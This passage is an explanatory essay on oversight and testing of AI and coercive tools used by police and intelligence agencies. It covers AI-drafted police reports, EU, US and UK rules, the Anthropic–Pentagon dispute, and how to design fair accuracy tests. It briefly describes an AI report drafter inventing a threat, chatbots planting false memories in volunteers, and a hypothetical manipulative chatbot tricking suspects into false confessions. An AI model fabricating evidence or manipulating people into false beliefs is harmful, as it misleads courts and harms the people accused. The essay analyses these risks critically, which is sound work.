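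There is little evidence on how often this happens in real investigations. May and Milne's research on sycophantic chatbots concerned witnesses. One recent mistake does at least fit the pattern. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) cites an October 2026 report by Australia's ABC News that a police officer had tried Draft One on an old case. The draft said that a person with a hidden gun had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the footage the woman said there were no threats. An officer who already thought the person was dangerous might easily have left the error in. But one mistake can't show that the software's errors tend to suggest guilt. Testing that would require comparing many drafts with the footage and counting the errors in both directions.

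If the officer had missed the invented threat, it could have become evidence. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that the police report is often the only official record of an incident and shapes decisions about charges, detention and plea bargains. The next officer to look the person up would find a history of threats. The officer who signed the report might also come to remember the threat, since the draft may be all he has to refresh his memory a year later. And if the police measured the software's accuracy by how much of each draft officers left unchanged, the missed error would count as a success. Arrests of people on Chicago's list and confessions after failed polygraph tests can similarly make those tools look accurate.

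### Cheap enough to spread

The CIA needed guards, doctors, aircraft and secret prisons to interrogate at least 119 people, but once a company has built a report-writing program, each additional report costs very little. Axon says officers used its program, Draft One, for more than 100,000 incident reports in its first year. If officers missed serious errors in only 1% of those reports (a hypothetical rate), there would be more than 1,000 false records.

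A weak tool can spread even more easily when it is sold together with other products. In Kennewick, Washington, an assistant police chief said a new contract for body cameras and Tasers would have cost about the same with or without the AI features. The department took the AI features but has not yet switched them on. Such a buyer has little financial reason to ask whether the AI works. Axon has contracts with 17,000 law enforcement agencies, so it can offer the same deal to many others.

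Most of these customers would struggle to find out for themselves whether the tools work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, about three-quarters of American police departments have fewer than 25 officers, and most lack the expertise to judge such tools. Even Manchester, with about 250 officers, relied on university researchers for its trial.

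### AI tools are easier to test and to drop

But low cost also makes AI tools easier to test. The Australian officer could run Draft One on a finished case, compare the result with the recording and find the invented threat before it harmed anyone. Nobody can test a new interrogation technique on a recording of a past interrogation. Researchers can also use old footage to check whether a program agrees with people. *Artificial intelligence in police research* compared a program's analysis of body-camera videos from an earlier randomised trial with the scores human observers had already given them. The program's results supported the same conclusion as the original trial, although several of the observers' measures matched none of the program's output.

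The legal obstacles are usually smaller too. The CIA's reviewers said a real test of its techniques would be an experiment on prisoners. In Manchester, a university ethics board approved the trial, and officers could opt out. The researchers also had the time stamps that police computers already record. Software can keep much better records than the CIA's interrogators did, if the buyer insists on it. The Hertfordshire tool shows which parts of an interview it used, and the police there must disclose every version of a statement if the case goes to court.

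Agencies can also drop software more easily than an interrogation program, because they don't have a secret prison to explain. Manchester and Anchorage rejected Draft One after months-long trials, and Los Angeles and Chicago eventually dropped their crime prediction programs. Stopping will be harder for Rialto, which has signed up for nine years.

AI improves quickly, and this is the most serious problem with using old failures to predict new ones. The 2024 Manchester trial used a version of Draft One built on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In Hertfordshire, the developers removed many of the invented details during the pilot, and Walley and Glasspoole-Bird supported testing a second version. By contrast, McCormick's detector could never have improved, because it had no working parts. More practice could not have fixed the basic problem with torture either, which is that an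 innocent person has nothing true to reveal.

So the Manchester result is weak evidence about how accurate Draft One is today. It is probably better evidence about whether the tool saves time, because officers still have to check the draft and enter data. But a seller can always say that the next version will fix the problem, and an agency that accepts this will never learn from a failed trial. News of the invented threat in Australia came two and a half years after Axon launched Draft One.

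As with the CIA, testimonials and sellers' own figures still persuade police to buy technology that has not passed an independent test. But criticism can change what police do, at least in American departments that have to ask a city council for money. Intelligence services are closer to the CIA's situation, since they can buy and use a tool without telling the public that it exists. A service that used AI to question detainees could record every session in full, which would make its claims much easier to check, but it could also destroy the recordings, as the CIA did with those of Abu Zubaydah's interrogation.

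## Which laws and watchdogs would catch an AI tool that fails?

Hardly any law would stop an agency from adopting an AI tool that does not work. Most rules on government AI set out which uses are legal and what paperwork they need. Few require an agency to show outsiders that a tool is accurate, and fewer still require it to show that the tool achieves more than the agency's existing methods. The main AI rules in the European Union and the United States also exclude much of the work of intelligence services, whose tools are the hardest for outsiders to check. These rules cover only AI, so they do not apply to an ordinary polygraph.

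### What the European Union bans

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and has banned some uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Four of the bans matter for coercive tools.

| Banned | Still legal |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people in a way that distorts their decisions and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | Influence that does no such harm |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or their personality | Helping officers assess facts linked to a crime; forecasting where crimes will happen |
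| Reading emotions from faces, voices or bodies at work or in education | Doing the same in a police interview or at a border |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Searching for certain victims, responding to threats to life or terrorism, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

The limits of the emotion ban are hard to defend. The Act's preamble cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It also mentions the unequal power of employers and teachers. But the science is no better for police interrogations, and a detective has more power over a suspect than most employers have over their staff.

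The ban on manipulation contains no exception for police, so it could cover a police chatbot that tricked a suspect into a false confession. But a suspect who has come to believe his own confession won't complain, so someone else would have to notice the deception before the ban could be enforced.

The exceptions for live face recognition come closest to making police justify a tool to an outsider before using it. A judge or an independent authority must agree that the search is necessary and proportionate, though in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. They must also report each use to regulators. London's vans, which scan for thousands of wanted people at once, would be unlikely to qualify. But the judge decides whether a particular search is justified, not how often such searches find anybody.

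### What the EU has delayed

The Act classes many other police tools as "high-risk", which means they are legal but their makers and users have extra duties. This category includes AI lie detectors for police and border guards, software for assessing the reliability of evidence, and scores for a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim. Chicago's first list, which rated people as likely murder victims, would probably have counted as high-risk. PredPol's maps would probably have been neither banned nor classed as high-risk, because they rated places rather than people.

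These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason was that the standards bodies had missed deadlines for the technical standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers how companies should manage quality. The same legislation also banned intimate deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026 but have little to do with security agencies' tools.

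The high-risk rules seem to demand too little of the tools discussed here. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues instead that the rules demand too much and that delaying them only bought Brussels time.

Once the duties apply, a maker will have to give its system an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions, but the Act sets no minimum. The maker of a screening test could truthfully state a high accuracy even if nearly all of the test's flags were wrong because what it screens for is rare. The buyer will have to assess the risks to people's rights before using the tool, but the assessment does not have to include evidence of benefit.

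Makers of most high-risk police tools will also check their own compliance. The EU will keep a register of high-risk systems, but police and border systems will be listed in a section that the public cannot see. Under the 2024 text, public authorities' existing systems had until August 2030 to comply. Regulators will be able to demand documents and, in some cases, order tests, which could expose a bad tool if the regulator has enough staff and a reason to look.

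European data protection law provides a partial check on AI tools that fail. Police must show that their processing of personal data is necessary, and consult the data protection authority before starting some high-risk projects. A determined authority could insist on evidence that a tool works.

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. An intelligence service could therefore use a manipulative chatbot on a detainee without breaking the Act, though human rights law would still apply. If the service lent the chatbot to an ordinary police force, the Act would apply to the police.

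### The White House's rules

The main American rules come from a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, known as M-25-21. Under these rules, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Crime forecasts, risk scores for individuals and face recognition used to identify suspects are presumed to be high-impact.

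Federal agencies had a year to apply minimum practices to such systems or stop using them. They must test a system under realistic conditions before use, monitor it afterwards, train the people who run it and offer some way to appeal. They must also write an impact assessment that states the expected benefit and supports it with figures or other analysis. On paper, that requirement makes these rules better than the AI Act.

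But nobody outside the agency has to see the test results before the tool goes into use. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, but that person can work for the same agency. The agency's chief AI officer can exempt small pilots, and can waive any of the practices if they would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work. The same officer is responsible for encouraging the agency to use more AI. That conflict of interest is much milder than Mitchell and Jessen's, because the officer doesn't profit from each tool. Agencies must publish lists of their AI uses and summaries of their waivers, so outsiders at least know where to start asking questions.

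The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems, such as computers used for intelligence work or military command. Reason's *The Intelligence Community's AI Revolution*, an opinion piece, warned that the memorandum pushed agencies to adopt AI quickly while potentially exempting intelligence agencies from its safeguards. In October 2024 the Biden administration had told agencies, in a separate framework for national security, to test high-impact AI and weigh its benefits against its risks. Agencies' own officials could waive those requirements too, and a president can rewrite or withdraw such a framework without Congress.

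The White House rules don't bind city police either, although cities bought most of the crime prediction software and gunshot sensors. State laws vary, and since January 2026 California has required police to keep the first draft of any report that AI helped write. A department there could now count the mistakes its officers corrected, but the law doesn't require anyone to.

### American watchdogs in 2026

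In the United States, such failures have mostly become public because an auditor or watchdog asked for evidence after an agency had been using a tool for years. GAO did this with the TSA's behaviour detection officers, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did it with the NSA's collection of phone records.

The Board has been much weaker since January 2025, when President Donald Trump removed its three Democratic members. That left one member on a five-seat board that needs three to conduct official business. Two of the three sued, and their lawsuit was still going on in November 2026. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) describes their dismissal as without cause and warns that the case could affect other agencies. Filling the empty seats would let the Board work again, but members who expect to be fired for an unwelcome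 report may be less inclined to write one. The government argues that a president who answers to voters should be able to remove officials who exercise executive power. That argument is weaker for a body that mainly advises and reports.

Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. That September, a federal judge found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but did not reinstate them. Trump did not dismiss the inspectors general of Homeland Security and Justice, whose offices had criticised those departments' use of polygraphs. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security cut nearly all the staff of its civil rights office, which had investigated complaints about the department's treatment of travellers and immigrants. After advocacy groups sued, the department said it would still perform the office's legal duties. *The Anti-Corruption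 Tracker* (Schulkin, Markopoulos and Nir, 2026) keeps a running record of such changes across the executive branch.

GAO works for Congress, so the president cannot simply dismiss its auditors. GAO can publish an embarrassing report and recommend that an agency spend less on a tool, but it cannot order the agency to stop using it. It also has more trouble getting information from intelligence agencies than from the TSA. The congressional intelligence committees have better access to secrets, but the CIA kept most of their members uninformed about its interrogation programme for years.

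### Britain's register and its courts

Britain has no general AI law like the EU's. Its national centre for AI in policing, which opened in June 2026, is meant to help forces test and adopt AI. When ministers announced the centre in January, they promised a public register of the tools that police use, including how forces had checked their reliability. If forces fill it in properly, the register would be more open than the EU's secret one. But no statute requires a force to show, before buying a tool, that it catches more criminals or saves time. Forces sometimes run a serious evaluation anyway, as in the Hertfordshire trial of AI-written witness statements.

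A court has already made one British police force look for evidence of bias in an AI tool. Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police over live face recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled, among other things, that the force had broken its legal duty to consider equality, because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police later commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's test, which measured accuracy and bias.

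The case suggests that an ordinary legal duty can produce good evidence if someone has the money and patience to sue. But the duty concerns unequal treatment, so a tool that was equally useless for everyone would not breach it.

British intelligence services need a warrant for their most intrusive surveillance, and a senior judge must approve the minister's decision to issue one. The minister and the judge must consider whether less intrusive methods could achieve the same thing, which is close to asking for added value in the strong sense. But they consider this one warrant at a time, before anyone knows what the surveillance will produce.

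Britain also tried a broader review in 2016. While Parliament was debating new surveillance powers, the government asked David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, whether the services needed four powers to collect data in bulk. His small team had security clearance and included a technical expert and a former intelligence officer. They studied about 60 cases and considered whether other methods would have worked. Anderson concluded in a published report that three of the powers had a proven operational case and that the fourth, bulk hacking, had a distinct but not yet proven one. The services supplied the cases, so he probably saw more successes than failures. Even so, the CIA's programme never had a review like this, and a government could order one for AI tools without passing a law.

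### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also restrict how an agency uses it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to restrict the US Defense Department's use. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

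In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress had created mainly to guard against foreign sabotage.

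The government argued that officials accountable to the public should decide how the armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that the military call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the company's limits. He also feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued in a brief supporting the government that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. This argument is serious, because few people would want a general to wait on the phone for a software company during a battle, and Anthropic's leaders are not elected.

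Anthropic replied that it was not trying to run military operations. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Two courts reached opposite results under two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling the company a threat. Lin also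 wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority thought the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk.

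On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request.

Neither case was about whether Claude does its job well, and a supplier's terms would rarely raise that question because they are a contract about what the customer may do. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, cannot shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and has no technical means of enforcing its limits. If an agency used Claude to question a detainee and the detainee made everything up, Anthropic would have no way of finding out. A supplier also has little commercial reason to look for such failures.

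The limit on autonomous weapons is a partial exception, because Anthropic based it on what it knew about how the model fails. Such warnings from makers are valuable, and punishing a company that gives one could discourage others from doing the same, whichever side is right about the law. The government could answer that it punished hostility and unreliability, not candour, but a cautious supplier may not be sure that its own warning would be seen as candour.

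By Lin's account, the Pentagon and the companies that host Claude test each new version before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing the answers with those of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests. The tests could catch a model that is bad at summarising documents, but they are much less likely to reveal whether its work leads to better intelligence.

In the table below, outside review means review by someone who works for neither the agency nor the supplier.

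| Regime | Proof of accuracy | Proof of benefit | Outside review | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk police tools (from December 2027) | Yes, with no minimum | No | Mostly after use begins | Not in the public register |
| EU, live face recognition | Not yet | Only that each use is necessary | Judge or independent authority | Yearly totals |
| EU AI Act, national security | No | No | No | No |
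| US, high-impact federal uses | Testing before use | Expected benefit only | Not required | Lists of uses and waivers |
| US, national security systems | Under internal rules | Under internal rules | Depends on Congress and watchdogs | Very little |
| UK, police | Reasonable checks for bias | No | Courts and inspectors, afterwards | Promised register |
| UK, intelligence warrants | No | Only that each warrant is necessary | Senior judge | Yearly report |
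| Supplier's terms | No | No | No | Sometimes |

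## How could an agency test such a tool, and is testing it right?

An agency can test a tool properly even if no law requires it to. Suppose a company offers a border agency a chatbot that interviews travellers and flags those it rates as likely attackers. The company says the chatbot is 99.9% accurate. Testing a real chatbot of this kind would be difficult.

### Designing the test

The agency should start by writing down what it wants the chatbot to achieve and what the chatbot would replace. Claiming that the chatbot is "99.9% accurate" is useless, because attackers are so rare that a chatbot could reach that figure by flagging nobody. A better claim is that the chatbot finds more dangerous travellers than officers' ordinary questions do, for the same number of searches. The agency should compare the chatbot with the best alternative it could afford, not with doing nothing.

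The agency then needs travellers about whom somebody knows the truth. Real attackers are too rare, so it could hire actors to cross the border with dummy weapons and false stories. But actors have much less to fear than attackers, and nobody can say in advance whether that makes them easier or harder to catch. The agency should therefore also search some real travellers at random, whatever score the chatbot gave them, because searching only the people it flagged would not reveal whom it had missed. Random searches will find hardly any attackers, but they will show how often the chatbot clears people with weapons or forged papers.

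The officers who do the searches must not know why they are searching someone. The Department of Homeland Security's study of airport screening broke this rule. The border agency could follow it by sending officers a single list that mixes flagged travellers, randomly chosen travellers and actors. The company's staff should not know who the actors are either.

Before the first interview, the agency should write down the score at which the chatbot flags someone, the number of people in the test and the result that would count as failure, and give a copy to someone outside the agency. Otherwise, staff who want to buy the chatbot can keep trying new measures until one looks good. If a useless tool has a 5% chance of passing any one measure by luck, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent measures.

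The agency also has to count what happens to the people it wrongly flags. A thousand false flags that each lead to a quarter-hour conversation will take up 250 hours and make some people miss their flights. If officers detain and pressure people, the consequences are far more serious, and some may appear only decades later. In January 2007 Khalid Shaykh Mohammad, whom the CIA had waterboarded in 2003, made statements to the FBI at Guantánamo Bay. The Military Commissions Trial Judiciary's *Mr. Mohammad's Motion to Suppress Letterhead Memorandum Statements* (2026) concerned whether he had made them voluntarily or whether the CIA's coercion still tainted them. The judge threw them out in August 2026, according to the Center for Victims of Torture's *CVT Responds as Key Evidence Derived from Torture is Excluded in 9/11 Case* (2026). Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Guantanamo Dispatch* in October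 that a judge had also thrown out the confessions of another defendant in the case, Mustafa al-Hawsawi.

In *Guantánamo's 'Betrayal of Our Values' Has a Human Face*, Mark Fallon writes that the September 11 trial is now due to start in June 2028, almost 27 years after the attacks. Fallon was deputy commander of a Pentagon task force that built cases against Guantánamo detainees. He says the task force and the prosecutors declined to pursue cases based on coerced statements, including that of Mohamedou Ould Slahi, whom the United States held for nearly 15 years without charging him. A six-month test of an interrogation method would have missed all of these consequences, so an agency has to estimate them separately.

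People with nothing to gain from the result should run the test, as university researchers did for the police in Manchester, New Hampshire. They need the right to publish what they find. They also need access to the raw records, so that they don't depend on the agency's staff for their facts, as the CIA's outside reviewers did.

Finally, the agency should set a date on which it will stop using the chatbot unless someone with the power to refuse agrees to renew it. Without such a date, critics have to prove that a tool is useless before anyone will give it up, which is roughly what happened with behaviour detection at American airports. A deadline shifts the burden of proof to the agency, but it doesn't guarantee a serious review. Congress renewed the legal authority behind the NSA's collection of phone records several times before letting it expire in 2020.

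A company may also replace the AI model behind its product every few months. If the tool only scores recordings, the agency can run each new version on the old recordings overnight. A chatbot that asks its own questions is harder to retest, because a new version would ask different questions and people would give different answers. The agency would have to conduct new interviews for every major version or keep using the old one.

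### The rule of three

Suppose the agency will accept the chatbot only if it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 innocent travellers. A trial in which it flags none of 100 innocent people would show very little, because a chatbot that wrongly flags 1 in 100 would still pass more than a third of the time.

If a tool's false positive rate is p, its chance of clearing n innocent people in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the agency needs a clean run so long that a tool with that rate would have managed it only 5% of the time:

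(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of 0.1%, the agency needs to test about 3,000 innocent people (3 ÷ 0.001) without a single false alarm. They have to be different people, because interviewing 300 volunteers ten times each would mostly show how the chatbot treats those 300.

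The table shows what each rate would mean for a million travellers, of whom 100 are hostile, if the chatbot caught 90 of the 100.

| False positive rate | Innocent people the test needs, with no false alarm | Innocent travellers flagged per million | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10 | 90% |

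So a chatbot that cleared 3,000 innocent people without a mistake could still be wrong about 11 of every 12 people it flagged. It might be much better than that, since 0.1% is only the highest false-positive rate that the test leaves reasonably possible, but the agency would not know. To show that about half of the chatbot's flags were correct, a company would need to test it on ten times as many innocent people.

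The test would also fail many good tools. A tool that wrongly flags only 1 person in 5,000 would fail 45% of the time, because a single false alarm among 3,000 people is enough. A larger test that allows a few mistakes is fairer. If the agency tested 10,000 innocent people and accepted up to four false alarms, that tool would pass about 95% of the time, while one that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 would pass only 3% of the time.

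Testing on this scale is expensive for interviews but practical for software that works in the background, such as the face recognition in London's police vans. Testing whether a tool catches hostile people takes fewer subjects. If the chatbot caught all 29 actors in a test, the agency could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of actors, but it could not be equally confident about real attackers.

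### What this test cannot cover

Some tools are supposed to prevent events so rare that nobody can tell whether their rate has fallen. If a country suffers one major attack every ten years on average, then by the rule of three it would have to go 30 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. By then the tool would be long obsolete. An agency can and should test whether a tool finds dummy bombs, but it has to infer from the results whether the tool would stop an attack.

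Attackers also learn how to avoid being caught. The National Research Council's finding that polygraphs do better than chance applied to people who had not been taught to beat them. An agency could give some of its actors the chatbot's manual and a month to practise against a copy, then compare the chatbot's detection rates for trained and untrained actors. The result would still go out of date as attackers found new tricks, which is another reason for an expiry date.

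The hardest case is a method that no ethics board would allow. Researchers can ask volunteers to put up with brief discomfort, but they cannot keep people awake for five days against their will or threaten their families. The CIA's reviewers raised this kind of objection. Old files can partly replace an experiment, but they don't show what a prisoner would have said without coercion.

If a method is too harmful to try on volunteers who can stop at any time, there is little reason to let officers use it on prisoners who can't. Doctors sometimes use unproven treatments in emergencies, but they do so to help the patient, who usually agrees. A prisoner suffers for the benefit of other people. Nobody has been able to test whether the method saves lives, which a defender of coercion would have to assume in order to argue that thousands of lives outweigh one man's suffering.

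Researchers can still test mild versions of some of these methods, as they did when they had a chatbot ask volunteers misleading questions about a robbery. These experiments are better at showing that a tool is bad than at showing that it is safe. If a chatbot plants false memories in relaxed volunteers, an agency should not use it on frightened detainees. If it doesn't, it might still plant them in detainees, who may be more suggestible.

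### Looking for evidence against the policy

O'Mara and Schiemann have proposed that before officials adopt a policy, they should have to look for evidence against it and answer what they find. Officials who already favour a method will easily find reasons to think it works, but they may never look for reasons to doubt it.

This would not have taken the CIA long in July 2002, because it already had two warnings about false answers: its own 1989 letter to the Senate and a recent comment from someone who knew the military training course. Under O'Mara and Schiemann's rule, the Justice Department's lawyers could have refused to write an opinion until they had seen both warnings. They might still have approved the techniques, but they could not have assumed that the experts all agreed.

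Officials can satisfy the rule with two feeble objections and a paragraph dismissing them. The rule would work better if a critic of the policy wrote the case against it. In 2002 the obvious candidates were the FBI agents who had questioned Abu Zubaydah and objected to the CIA's plan. Their memorandum would also have stayed on file, so a later inspector could have compared its predictions with what happened.

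### The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group

The US government eventually set up an organisation to study interrogation. In 2006 the Intelligence Science Board, a panel that advised the intelligence agencies, reported that nobody had scientifically validated the accusatory methods Americans used, and recommended a research programme. In August 2009 a task force appointed by President Barack Obama proposed the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, which started work in early 2010. The FBI housed it, and the CIA and the Pentagon supplied some of its leaders. Its jobs were to question the most important terrorism suspects without coercion and to fund research on how to do this well.

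According to Knowles (2020), in *Torture and Institutional Design*, the group had about 50 permanent staff and had reportedly sent out teams 34 times by early 2016. Time reported that its officials had helped question Faisal Shahzad, who tried to bomb Times Square, and suspects in the 2010 bombings of World Cup parties in Uganda. The research it funded led to more than 100 scientific journal articles and mostly favoured rapport.

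In February 2016, while Donald Trump was campaigning to bring back waterboarding, the group's director, Frazier Thompson, said publicly that coercion does not work. New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) quoted him describing everything the group did as "humane, lawful and based on the best science available". The research gives good reason to prefer rapport, but Thompson's claim about coercion went beyond that research, because no scientist had been able to test severe coercion.

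By then the group was already losing influence. Congress had ordered a review of the Army's interrogation manual, which still let interrogators isolate prisoners, cover their eyes and ears, and limit them to four hours of sleep a day. In *Obama's Anti-Torture Team Has One Job*, BuzzFeed News reported on an early draft of the law that it had obtained. The draft said that the group's report "shall include" recommendations for the manual and that the reviewers had to consider them. The final version changed "shall include" to "may include". An anonymous source blamed House Republicans who disliked the group. A congressional aide instead remembered a worry that the Senate's wording was so broad that it could affect the questioning of ordinary criminals.

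The group was the only federal body set up to find out which interrogation methods work. But according to Knowles, its report did not assess the coercive methods in the manual, which were still legal, or propose any changes, although the law allowed it to do both.

Knowles, a law professor, thinks the group's design doomed it. Security agencies want reports of threats, and he argues that coercion is more likely to produce them, even when they are false. Sending in the group also meant pushing aside an agency's own interrogators, who resented it. Even the FBI, its parent agency, kept teaching the Reid Technique at its academy. Thompson left early in 2016 after clashing with the FBI's leaders. After Obama left office, the group had no powerful protector. In 2017 its research director resigned in protest, its research budget shrank, and it seems to have stopped conducting interrogations.

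Much of this fits the CIA's history, but Knowles offers no measurements showing that coercion produces more reports of threats. His explanation also has trouble accounting for early 2017, when, according to CNAS's *Thank the “Deep State” for Quashing Trump’s Torture Plans* (2017), career military and intelligence officials rejected a draft order that would have revived the methods of 2002. Those officials may have feared prosecution or learned something from the CIA's experience. Either way, an agency can resist a return to waterboarding and still not want outsiders to tell it how to question people.

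The group may also have been less impressive than its title. In HuffPost's *Obama's Secret Elite Interrogation Squad May Not Be So Elite*, unnamed officials said that some recruits had never interrogated anyone and received only a week's training. One was a former infantryman who judged a detainee in an exercise by gut instinct. If such cases were typical, other agencies had a good reason to avoid working with the group. Humane methods should face the same test as coercive ones, but the group's interrogation teams worked mostly in secret, so outsiders cannot compare the teams' information with what other interrogators got.

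The group still officially existed in August 2020, when the Pentagon last amended *DoD Support to the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group (HIG)* (2010), and it got a new director in 2021. It is unclear from public records whether the group is questioning anyone or funding any research in 2026.

### The Méndez Principles

The effort to spread non-coercive interviewing has continued outside the US government. In 2016 Juan Méndez, then the UN special rapporteur on torture, called for an international standard, and a group of experts published one in May 2021, usually called the Méndez Principles. Under these six principles, interviewing should rest on science, law and ethics, and should aim at accurate information while protecting the interviewee's legal rights. Interviewers should have special training and take account of anything that makes a person vulnerable. Their institutions should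 be accountable, and governments should put the principles into law and practice.

The principles are not binding, and a government can praise them while its police carry on as before. But they are useful to anyone designing a test, because they describe the method a coercive tool has to outperform. Almost any chatbot might look good compared with tired officers who have had a week's training. A company that claims its chatbot adds something should compare it with interviewers who have learned this method.

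### The moral objection

Some opponents of torture dislike this line of argument. If someone says that torture is wrong because it doesn't work, she seems to accept that it would be fine if it did. She would also have no argument against a chatbot that frightened detainees into telling the truth. Hassner advises opponents to rely on the moral case, which avoids this problem.

The usual reply is that even a perfect test result could not make torture legal, because the laws against it do not depend on whether it works. The Convention Against Torture allows no justification for torture, including war and public emergency. Knowles notes that many courts and scholars count the ban among the few rules of international law that apply everywhere without exception. The Third Geneva Convention goes further for prisoners of war and forbids any form of coercion to get information from them.

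Effectiveness is still worth arguing about because officials have used claims of effectiveness to get around the law. President George W. Bush said in 2006 that the Justice Department had reviewed the CIA's methods extensively and found them lawful (Orpett, 2026, *9/11's Legacy of Torture*). The department's 2005 opinion relied partly on the CIA's untested success stories. Showing that such stories are false removes an argument that persuaded government lawyers, and doing so doesn't mean accepting torture that works. But the episode also shows the limits of putting the law first, since the law offers little protection if the government's own lawyers decide in secret what it means.

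Most coercive AI tools are not torture, and their legality should depend partly on whether they work, as it does under European data protection law. A person who objects to face recognition because it leads police to arrest the wrong people should object less if those mistakes stop. She may still have other objections, such as not wanting the police to know which protests she attends, and those could grow stronger as the software improves.

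The worry that testing will improve coercion is harder to answer. CIA medical staff monitored waterboarding, and the agency's rules later required salt water instead of plain water, because a prisoner who swallows too much plain water can die. The change made the method safer, and the Justice Department cited that change when it approved waterboarding again in 2005. The danger is greater with AI, because a developer who learns which questions made people give in can train the next version on those questions.

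An agency could reduce this risk by having independent lawyers decide whether a tool is legal before anyone tests it, and by scoring the tool on whether people's answers are true instead of how much they say. The outside testers could also keep the transcripts and give the developer only the totals. That would make it harder for the developer to fix innocent mistakes, such as a badly translated question, but it would deny them a record of what frightened people respond to.
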